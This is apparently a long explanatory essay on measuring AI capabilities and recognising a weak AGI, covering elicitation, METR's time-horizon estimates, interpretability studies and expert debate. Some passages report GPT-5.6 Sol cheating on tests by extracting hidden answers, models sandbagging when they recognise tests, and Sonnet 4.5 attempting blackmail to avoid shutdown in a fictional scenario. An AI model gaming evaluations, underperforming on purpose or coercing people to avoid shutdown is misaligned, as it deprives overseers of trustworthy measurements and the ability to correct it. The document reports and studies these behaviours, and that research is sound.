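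The PaLM results provide an example. With working, the model with 62 billion weights scored 29.9% on GSM8K. Without it, the model with 540 billion weights scored only 17.9%. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their number of weights:

540 ÷ 62 ≈ 9

By this estimate, a few worked examples were worth at least as much as nine times the training compute. But the larger PaLM had read too little text for its size, and a better-planned model with the same compute would have scored higher. That makes the gain look too big. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate using newer models from Anthropic, and found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets, most of which involved less mathematics. (On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation made no sense.)

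They applied the method to other techniques too, using published results instead of new experiments:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original compute |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the model solved examples | over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on some others | none |
| Asking for step-by-step working | over 9 on several benchmarks, 1.2 to 2 in the second estimate | none |
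| Teaching the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on some tasks, none in translation | about 0.1% |
| Generating 100 solutions and having a trained checker pick one | over 26 in mathematics | about 0.05% |
| Choosing better among thousands of candidate programs | about 6 in coding | about 0.45% |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed gave a gain above 5, and some gave more than 20. A few estimates were in the thousands, and one was over a million, which they considered implausible. They also warned that researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their own technique looks best.

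A gain of 20 doesn't make a model equivalent to one with 20 times the training, because more training tends to improve many abilities at once, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. The figures are more useful as a warning against estimating a model's abilities from its training compute. GPT-3's score on GSM8K tripled with no change in its training compute.

Some improvements can't be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, because no amount of extra training would match them. A language model on its own can't play Minecraft or order a robot to mix chemicals, however much text it is trained on, but researchers got GPT-4 to do both by connecting it to other software. Davidson and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test for dangerous abilities with the best techniques available, and still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

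### How much elicitation still matters

Asking a model to reason step by step now makes little difference, at least on easy problems, because many models reason at length without being asked. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared prompts on 100 problems across three successive models, ending with GPT-5. Asking for steps added 5 percentage points for each of the first two models and 2 for GPT-5, which scored 97% without it.

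The same experiment included a more elaborate prompt that constrained the model's reasoning. It was the best prompt for the two older models, but on the full benchmark GPT-5 scored 2.36 points lower with it than with the simple request for steps. The difference is small, but it means an evaluator can't assume the best prompt for one model will be the best for its successor.

On longer tasks, the harness can matter far more than the wording of the prompt, as it did when Astra kept its reasoning between moves in ARC-AGI-3. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting paper in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Good elicitation also takes skilled work. In one study, METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting its harness to two models and gave the others less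 attention.

An evaluator also cannot easily tell when to stop. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models more room to think, summaries of earlier work and repeated chances to submit an answer. On a benchmark of health questions, the extra compute helped little. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, but the paper notes that the harness may have suited the task badly, or the automatic grader may have been unable to register further improvement. Scores would level off in all three cases, so the plateau alone cannot show which explanation is right. The paper calls its results a conservative lower bound because it used only one simple harness.

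### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself can keep running.

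GPT-5.6 Sol was difficult to test because it often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

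The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this gives GPT-5.6 a figure close to that of Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so this method can underestimate its ability.

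Counting cheating as success overstates ability, because finding the answer to a week's work isn't the same as doing the work. It also puts the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

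METR says none of these numbers is a robust measurement of what the model can do. It had estimated 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top is 8 times the bottom when METR counts cheating as failure, and nearly 900 times when it discards the attempts that involved cheating.

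METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems in software and research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This approach is sensible for an ordinary new model but less reassuring if the worry is a sudden break in the trend, because using the trend to fill in a missing measurement assumes that no break has happened.

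Even an exact time horizon for software tasks wouldn't show whether a system is general. The cheating is also ambiguous evidence, because a model that finds a bug its testers overlooked might have devised a new approach or applied a trick it had practised many times in training. Researchers have also found that models can recognise tests and underperform on them, although the experiments in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) concern models that researchers had instructed or trained to underperform.

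### Whether wide release solves the problem

A few evaluators can't think of every prompt and harness, but perhaps a million users can, and two cases give this idea some support. Kojima and colleagues, most of them at the University of Tokyo, made their discovery with a model they could reach through OpenAI's public service. In the spring of 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, outside programmers built AutoGPT, which let people use the model as a simple autonomous agent. It had GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks, store them and carry them out one by one.

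Users are good at finding useful abilities that appear after a single prompt, but a weak AGI's general intelligence might be neither useful to them nor so quick to appear. Most people who tried to teach the slow learner a card game would give up after a few bad rounds and use another product. They would have no reason to give it hundreds of lessons to see whether it improved, and many products wouldn't let it retain the lessons anyway.

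Late discovery is a more serious problem, because by the time users find an ability, the developer has already used the compute and connected the model to tools and customers, and may be training a larger one. The developer can still restrict a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy. Many of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied for improving trained models cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so people who could never afford to build such a model could still make it more capable. This is one reason they recommend a safety margin.

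Developers can therefore learn a lot about a model by releasing it widely, but they learn it too late to decide whether to release that model. The findings would be more useful if developers waited for them before training a larger model. Giving outside researchers limited access before release would bring some of the same benefit with less risk, though a few hundred researchers will try fewer things than the public.

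### Late discoveries and general intelligence

An ability that researchers find late isn't necessarily general intelligence. Kojima and colleagues took the success of one phrase on many kinds of task as a hint of broad reasoning abilities, and thought the models were unlikely to be merely memorising, but Wei and colleagues left open whether the models were really reasoning.

A drilled system could also benefit from writing out its steps. Its training text would include many worked solutions, and it might have a routine for each kind of step but be unable to run several in a row without writing anything down. Writing down one result would let it use that result in the next routine. The phrase "Let's think step by step" also failed to help on the two sets of commonsense questions when Kojima and colleagues worded the request for an answer in the standard way.

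One of Wei and colleagues' experiments looks more like generalisation. They asked PaLM to join the last letters of the words in a name, and showed it worked examples using only two-word names. These examples raised the largest PaLM's accuracy on four-word names from about zero to 63%. Four-word names go beyond the examples, but only by repeating the same step more often, so the result is weak evidence against PaLM being a drilled system.

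Sometimes the improvement comes from the harness. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had stronger models write harnesses for weaker ones, whose scores rose without any change to their weights. On a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, the best harnesses reduced the questions to fixed rules, so the stronger model had worked out how to do most of the test for the weaker one. Many of the remaining errors came from a related test's harder questions, which asked what one person thinks another person thinks.

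An evaluator has to avoid giving a model too little help or too much. Suppose a weak AGI would pass a certain test 60% of the time with good elicitation but only 20% with poor elicitation, while other systems would pass 5% of the time either way. If the evaluator starts with a 10% chance that the model is a weak AGI, a failure lowers this to about 4.5% with good elicitation, but only to about 8.6% with poor elicitation.

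Too much help makes a pass weaker evidence of general intelligence. If the harness contains rules for solving the test, more systems without general intelligence will pass, just as they would if answers had leaked into a withheld-knowledge test.

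## Looking for general intelligence inside the model

Benchmarks, rediscovery tests and public release all rely on observing a model's behaviour. Ruthenis thinks that a weak AGI's behaviour would reveal too little, and that developers could reliably detect one only by inspecting the model's internals during training.

### Stopping training when the component forms

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis suggests building a tool that recognises the general-intelligence component and running it throughout training. The developer would stop training as soon as the tool detects the component forming. Researchers could then experiment on a real AGI that is still too weak to wipe out humanity.

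Ruthenis sees three problems with this. Nobody has such a tool. The component might grow from weak to superhuman so quickly that the developer would have to inspect the model very often, which could take a lot of time and money. And the captured system might still be extremely dangerous. He compares it to a computer copy of a human genius.

The faster the component grows, the more inspections delay training. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run has a million steps and the component takes 1,000 steps to grow from barely formed to dangerous. The developer needs about 1,000 inspections to be sure that one falls within that period. If training pauses for ten minutes each time, the inspections add about a week. If the component takes only 100 steps to grow, they add about ten weeks. The developer could save copies of the model and inspect them on other computers while training continued,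 but the component in the original model might be past its weak stage before the result came back.

Frequent inspection also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a tool has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm at each inspection, and the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one over 1,000 inspections. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because successive copies of a model are very similar. The same mistake might recur in copy after copy, so a persistent alarm wouldn't be much more convincing than a single one.

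How dangerous the captured system is depends partly on how early the tool detects it. Ruthenis would want the tool to detect it while it is at or below the level of an average person. The developer could also keep the system away from the internet and customers, though researchers can't learn much from it without giving it something to do.

Ruthenis expects there to be something to detect before the capability jump, because he calls the arrival of a mature AGI the most extreme case of grokking. In grokking, training gradually builds machinery inside a network, and the network's ability rises sharply once the machinery is complete. Researchers have studied grokking in detail in small networks, so we can check whether inspecting those networks would have given warning of the rise.

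### How a small network learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, to do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example with 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 − 113 = 13.

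There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the network saw only some of them in training. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, apparently because it had only memorised the answers. Its score on the unseen sums stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network did the sums. It turned each number into a rotation around a circle, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, and combined the two rotations with formulas from school trigonometry. For two numbers a and b and a possible answer c, the method is:

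w = 2πk/113

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

score for c = cos w(a + b − c)

The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far each number turns the circle. The right answer always scores 1 because it leaves a whole number of turns. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 does this by making a + b − c equal 113. But if k is 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, nearly as high. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. If k is 40, 14 scores −0.61, so over these two frequencies 13 totals 2 and 14 totals only 0.39.

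Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the network used, they could measure how far the new method had developed at earlier points in training. They measured the network's error with all other frequencies removed, to see how well the method worked by itself, and with only the frequencies it used removed, to see how well the network did without it. Both measures changed steadily before the score on unseen sums jumped.

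*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises the result as three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up. A circuit is a group of connected parts that does a particular job. The visible jump came in the last phase. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers had acted as noise that interfered with the general method, even after most of it was in place. Because training penalised large weights, it favoured the general method, which needed less weight to do the same job.

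Ruthenis describes a weak AGI in much the same way, as a system whose learned habits mostly override its new component. The experiment shows that a general method can form inside a network before it affects the score, and that researchers can measure its growth in the meantime. It doesn't show that general intelligence forms this way, because the network learned only a rule for 12,769 sums.

The measures also came too late to serve as a warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, says that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues, for example, had to know the key frequencies before they could calculate their measures. A developer could use what it learned from one network to monitor the next, but if it was looking for general intelligence, the first network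 would already have been an AGI.

Even the second network might do the task differently. *Clustering and Alignment* reports that earlier researchers found two methods of modular addition in transformers, which they named Clock and Pizza. A tool designed to recognise one could miss the other. If a task this simple has two solutions, a tool that recognised general intelligence in one model might miss it in another, unless Ruthenis is right that there is only one way to have it.

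### Induction heads and the shape of the loss

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, reports that induction heads form suddenly while a language model is being trained. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier in the text to the word it is processing. An induction head is an attention head that uses this information to continue a pattern that has already appeared.

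Suppose a story mentions a Mrs Quillfeather, and the model processes her name as two pieces, "Quill" and "feather". One head labels each piece of text with the piece before it, so "feather" gets the label "Quill". When "Quill" appears again, the induction head finds the piece with that label, "feather", and makes the model likely to predict it next. This works even if the name never appeared in training.

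To measure how well a model used its context, Olsson and colleagues compared its error on the 500th piece of a passage with its error on the 50th. During a short period early in training, the difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. A 0.4-nat difference means the model gave the correct 500th piece about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th, on average. Induction heads formed during the same period. Single-layer models, which can't form the two-step circuit, didn't show the sudden improvement. When the researchers changed the design of a small model to make the circuit easier to form, the improvement came earlier.

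For large models, the evidence was mainly that the internal change and the improvement happened at about the same time. The finding is still useful to someone looking for a weak AGI, because it provides a simple mechanism for handling strings a model has never seen. A circuit that only matches and copies can reproduce a made-up name, which looks like learning. The timing also means that inspecting the heads would have given little advance warning of the improvement.

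A more general method doesn't require researchers to know which circuit they are looking for. Every setting of a network's weights gives some loss, or training error. We can picture the loss as a landscape, with training as a walk downhill. The local learning coefficient, written λ, describes the shape of the valley the network has reached:

volume of settings with a loss within ε of the valley floor ≈ constant × ε^λ

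Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its best value is 0. If the loss is w², the weights within ε of the best loss lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The w⁴ loss is flatter near its minimum, so making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range of acceptable weights by a factor of only 10, compared with 100 for w². A lower λ roughly means a simpler solution, because the network can change its weights more without losing accuracy.

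Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues tracked this coefficient in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). They trained a two-layer language model with about three million weights for 50,000 steps. The points where the coefficient levelled off divided training into five stages, with boundaries at about steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. The model learned which words often follow which in the first stage and common phrases in the second. In the third, it developed the heads that label each piece of text with the preceding piece, and in the fourth, it formed induction heads.

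The researchers could find these stages without first describing an induction head. But the coefficient only indicated that the model was changing, so they had to examine its behaviour and heads to find out what it had learned. They already knew about induction heads, whereas a developer who saw an unexplained sixth stage in a large model might not know what to look for.

### A workspace inside current models

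The models that companies release are far larger than these networks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studied several of Anthropic's Claude models and found a small set of internal representations that the models can report, keep active and use for many different purposes.

The comparison comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes working outside awareness, and that we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read from. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts an image that pops into your head, which you can describe, with the circuits that adjust your posture, which you don't notice.

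To find such representations in a model, Gurnee and colleagues invented the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model is disposed to say because of its activity at a given layer. They calculated how a tiny change at that layer would affect the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points, and averaged the result over 1,000 passages:

J = average of (change in final layer ÷ tiny change in chosen layer)

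word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the model's activity at the chosen layer, and W is the table of numbers that turns the model's final activity into a score for each word. The other two operations rescale the activity and turn the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many passages identifies what the model could output in a wide range of situations, rather than what it is about to output in one.

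The researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such replacements changed the answer to the one that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

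Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the answers directly, to check whether the representation of "spider" contained some of "eight". Replacing the hidden step took effect earlier than replacing the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to have used the idea of a spider before working out the answer.

In another experiment, the researchers found the model's representation of a hidden step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the workspace and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but replacing it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Replacing the outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from reaching the workspace.

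The models also planned ahead, at least over a line of verse. Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night". At the start of the second line the lens already showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model, the line ended with "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model was choosing words to suit an ending it had not yet written.

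Several processes could use the same representation. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered different questions with China's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Many of the failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the workspace before the swap.

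More routine processes didn't depend on the workspace. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, it named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing most of the workspace's contents brought accuracy on questions with a hidden step close to zero, but barely affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions or judge whether a text was positive or negative. Performance in mathematics fell less when the model could write out its steps, which fits the earlier finding that models needed to write down intermediate results before they could use them.

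Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the models have subjective experience or reproduce the full architecture of the brain's workspace. They found the workspace in a model that had only learned to predict text, before its further training as an assistant. But they don't know when it forms, whether it forms gradually or abruptly, or how it depends on the model's size. A developer following Ruthenis's proposal would most want to measure these things.

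The outside experts Anthropic asked to assess the research include Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the two call the finding a landmark but point out that the model lacks, among other things, a lasting memory of events.

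Neel Nanda, who led the grokking research and now works at Google DeepMind, repeated the experiments on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He reproduced the main findings but not the results on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of a mistake or because the model was weaker. On questions with a hidden step, replacing the answer worked better than replacing the step. There is therefore evidence for some kind of workspace beyond Claude models, but the evidence for planning still comes mainly from them.

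Nanda also found that making the lens takes fairly little compute. Ten passages worked almost as well as 1,000, and making a lens for a model with 397 billion weights took about an hour on eight chips, using four passages. A developer could do this for many copies of a model during training. The expense that Ruthenis worries about may therefore be less of an obstacle than not knowing what to measure.

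### A workspace is not yet general intelligence

The workspace lets many operations use the same concept, which is part of what Ruthenis means by general intelligence. But a drilled system would also need something like this, to hold whatever fills the blanks in its routines and pass it from one routine to the next. Finding a workspace therefore does little to show whether a system is a weak AGI or a drilled one.

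The lens also works worst on new concepts, where the two should differ most. Each of its entries is a single word or piece of a word from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend it to phrases, but a concept that the model had just invented might have no name at all. Nearly every concept they replaced was familiar, such as a country or an animal. Nanda distinguishes finding the variables a model stores from finding the algorithms that compute them, and he thinks the lens does the first. A component that devised new methods would be an algorithm, so its results might pass through the workspace without revealing how the model had produced them.

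A better experiment would teach the model two invented concepts and then replace one with the other inside the workspace. If the model then drew the right conclusions in types of problem it had never seen with either concept, the workspace would at least be handling new material flexibly. A routine that only inserts new names into a template might still solve the easier problems, so the evaluator would need to vary the relations between the concepts as well as their names.

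Inspection can also help evaluators interpret a behavioural test, even if it can't identify general intelligence. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model processed the scenario. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the share of responses that described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda suspects that suppressing the words may partly have just kept them out of the responses. Even so, an evaluator who saw such words during a test of ability would have a reason to doubt a low score.

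### Whether anyone would know what to look for

Most of these successes depended on knowing what to look for. Nanda and colleagues had already analysed the finished network, and Olsson and colleagues were looking for a circuit that researchers had already described in smaller models. Gurnee and colleagues also knew their target when they followed a model that first trained on documents about cheating on programming tasks, then learned to cheat, and finally had safety training. After the first stage, before the model had practised cheating, the lens already showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" when the model began to answer ordinary programming requests. That is an early internal sign of the kind Ruthenis wants, but the researchers had chosen the list of words because they knew what the training was meant to instil.

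Researchers haven't agreed on a description of a general-intelligence component that could play the same role. Ruthenis offers several: an ability to navigate any environment, a generator of rules of thumb, a way of finding whatever knowledge is relevant, and an ability to keep pursuing a goal as circumstances change. These describe what the component would do, but they don't specify an arrangement of weights or a pattern of activity that a tool could search for. Researchers also have no model that everyone accepts as a weak AGI, so they couldn't check whether their tool recognised one.

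A measure can warn developers that something is forming inside a model without identifying it, just as a smoke detector works without identifying what is burning. If general intelligence forms through a gradual build-up, as the method for modular addition did, a measure such as the local learning coefficient might register the change. The developer could then pause training, look inside the model and run the most demanding tests of its ability to learn unfamiliar things, instead of running them at every step.

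This is a reasonable hope, but a large model learns thousands of things, and many of them might produce a similar signal. Suppose the measure changed noticeably 80% of the time when general intelligence was forming and 40% of the time when the model was learning something ordinary. The likelihood ratio would be only 2. The changes might also overlap and blur into a smooth curve. And if the component's contribution is as small as Ruthenis expects, a measure of the whole network could miss it. Researchers could measure one part of the network at a time, but they would have to either guess which part to measure or search them all and accept more false alarms.

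Researchers could test such measures on smaller problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that it is possible to cause or prevent grokking by controlling the size of a network's weights at the start of training. One team could train a hundred small networks on unfamiliar tasks, arranging for half to discover a general method and half only to memorise. A second team, which didn't know the tasks or the methods, would have to predict from the internals which networks were about to generalise. If it couldn't do this for simple rules, there would be little reason to trust the same measures to warn of an AGI.

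## Whether experts would agree that the line had been crossed

Suppose a developer found good evidence, inside a model or in its behaviour, that the model was a weak AGI. Managers, rival companies and governments would still have to accept that evidence before anyone slowed development. Experts have disagreed publicly since 2023 about whether AGI already exists, often while looking at the same test results.

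### The fire alarm argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no event before AGI would make it socially acceptable to treat AGI as imminent. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same.

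He thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. People leave anyway, because everyone knows that the others have heard it too and that leaving won't look foolish. He expects many signs of AGI but no equivalent of the alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what the signs mean.

One reason is that the impressive tasks machines master first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people have most overestimated. Some people once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it showed some progress in AI, but mainly it showed that playing chess well takes less general intelligence than they had thought.

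Yudkowsky also distrusts experts' sense of how far away an invention is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These examples show that a breakthrough can be close even when an expert doubts it, but they are selected cases, so they don't show how often experts are wrong.

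Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks alarms mostly help by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, giving nervous people something to cite besides their own judgement, or making it clear that someone in authority wants everyone to leave.

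Grace adds that people often act on dangers without any such signal. A few scientists' concern about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, although other scientists opposed them throughout. She expects concern about AI to grow in a similar way, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment. She thinks fear of looking foolish would slow this process but not stop it.

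A reader of *Beyond fire alarms* accepted that most dangers have no alarm, but thought this was bad news. Creating common knowledge takes a lot of work, and a society that hasn't developed a way to do it in advance won't have one when it needs it. Grace herself points out that people build fire alarms. Somebody writes the rule for leaving the building long before any fire, when caution isn't embarrassing, and everyone else only has to follow it.

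Events since then have partly supported both of them. Yudkowsky predicted that when only the last piece of AGI was missing, critics would still point out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. Language models now hold conversations, and the argument continues. After ChatGPT appeared, a reader of his essay asked in the comments whether ChatGPT was already an AGI or only seemed smart.

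But he also expected opinion to stay much the same until very near the end, and Grace's picture of gradual change fits the evidence better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same people gave nine months apart. They rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average among superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction, rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so if concern does spread from experts to everyone else, it had not spread far by May 2026.

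Yudkowsky allowed that one sign might be unmistakable, a running AGI. If Ruthenis is right about weak AGIs, people would miss even that sign, because they would take the AGI for an ordinary product.

### Claims that AGI is here

When two people disagree about whether a system is AGI, it helps to ask whether they would predict different results on any test. If they wouldn't, they disagree only about what "AGI" means, not about the system.

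The first claim to get wide attention came from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, based on early access to GPT-4. They gave it tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and drawing, many of which they invented to be unlike anything in its training. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete AGI, though it planned badly and had no lasting memory. Critics objected that OpenAI hadn't revealed its training text, so outsiders couldn't check how unfamiliar the tasks were.

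Someone who thinks an AGI must match an educated adult could accept every result that Bubeck and colleagues reported and still reject their conclusion, but that disagreement would be about the meaning of "AGI". Ruthenis's claim two months later that language models had no fluid intelligence was about what the models could do. He expected them to fail at anything their stored routines couldn't handle.

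In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had both worked at Google for years, argued in the magazine Noema that AGI was already here. They pointed to the breadth of the leading models, which could discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of task, work in many languages and follow instructions for tasks they had not been built to do. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many limitations.

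Agüera y Arcas and Norvig come close to saying that the models were weak AGIs. Their definition is sensible, and it doesn't require human-level ability, which would make a weak AGI impossible. But the breadth they described could also belong to a system drilled on the tasks it performs. ENIAC's engineers knew when a program was new to the machine, whereas nobody can be sure that an instruction is new to a language model.

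In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They assume that people have general intelligence and want to judge machines on the same kind of evidence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because few people reach it.

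For the first tier, Chen and colleagues cite a Turing test from March 2025 in which participants chatted by text and judged whether they were talking to a human. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people.

*Turing cycles* (2026), an essay on a philosophy blog, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and treats the question itself as more troubling than their answer. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that success on individual and often well-known tasks isn't the same as intelligence as a whole. A test could prove them wrong if they mean that the models would do much worse on unfamiliar tasks. But if they mean that nothing a statistical system does could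 ever count as intelligence, the dispute is about the word and no test could settle it.

Another critic objected that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes, because we formed the idea of intelligence by observing people, whereas engineers designed the models and know the principle on which they work. This is a good reason to require more evidence from a model than from a person, but it doesn't show that the model lacks general intelligence. Knowing that a network learned by predicting text doesn't tell us what it learned in order to predict well.

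The tiers have a more serious problem as a way to recognise a weak AGI. A drilled system might pass the first two, since both include things a developer can train for. The slow learner would fail the second and perhaps the first. Chen and colleagues therefore make a reasonable case that the models reached a high level, but a weaker case that they are general in the sense used here.

The claims about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 led to the same kind of argument. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI despite its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, because problems outside the test can be messier. Anyone could check that doubt about the system by giving Astra such problems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wrote the response to Chen and colleagues with two others, also denied that Astra was AGI. Someone using the definition in OpenAI's charter would have looked at paid work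 instead of games, and could have reached either verdict without disputing the score.

### When sceptics change the test

Chen and colleagues criticise people who respond to each success by predicting failure at the next, slightly harder task, and call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Deep Blue's success at chess is a reason to think this response can be legitimate, because success at a task may show that it was easier than anyone thought.

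Suppose you put the odds that a model is general at 1 to 99. You say in advance that a general system would have a 60% chance of passing a new test and any other system a 10% chance. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 6, so your odds should rise to 6 to 99, or a chance of about 6%. You can still doubt that the model is general, but you should doubt it a bit less than before. If you want to say instead that the test was easy all along, you need some reason besides the pass, such as finding similar questions in the training data.

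Very few experts make predictions precise enough for this. Yudkowsky describes a conference where a panel of leading researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident no AI could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, when the best result was 50 or 60%. Within a few months researchers had reached about 70%. This didn't disprove the prediction, but it was much closer to 80% than the researcher had probably expected.

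### What surveys of agreement measure

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the panel's own future opinion. In a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. To count, a system must be on sale and meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
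- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

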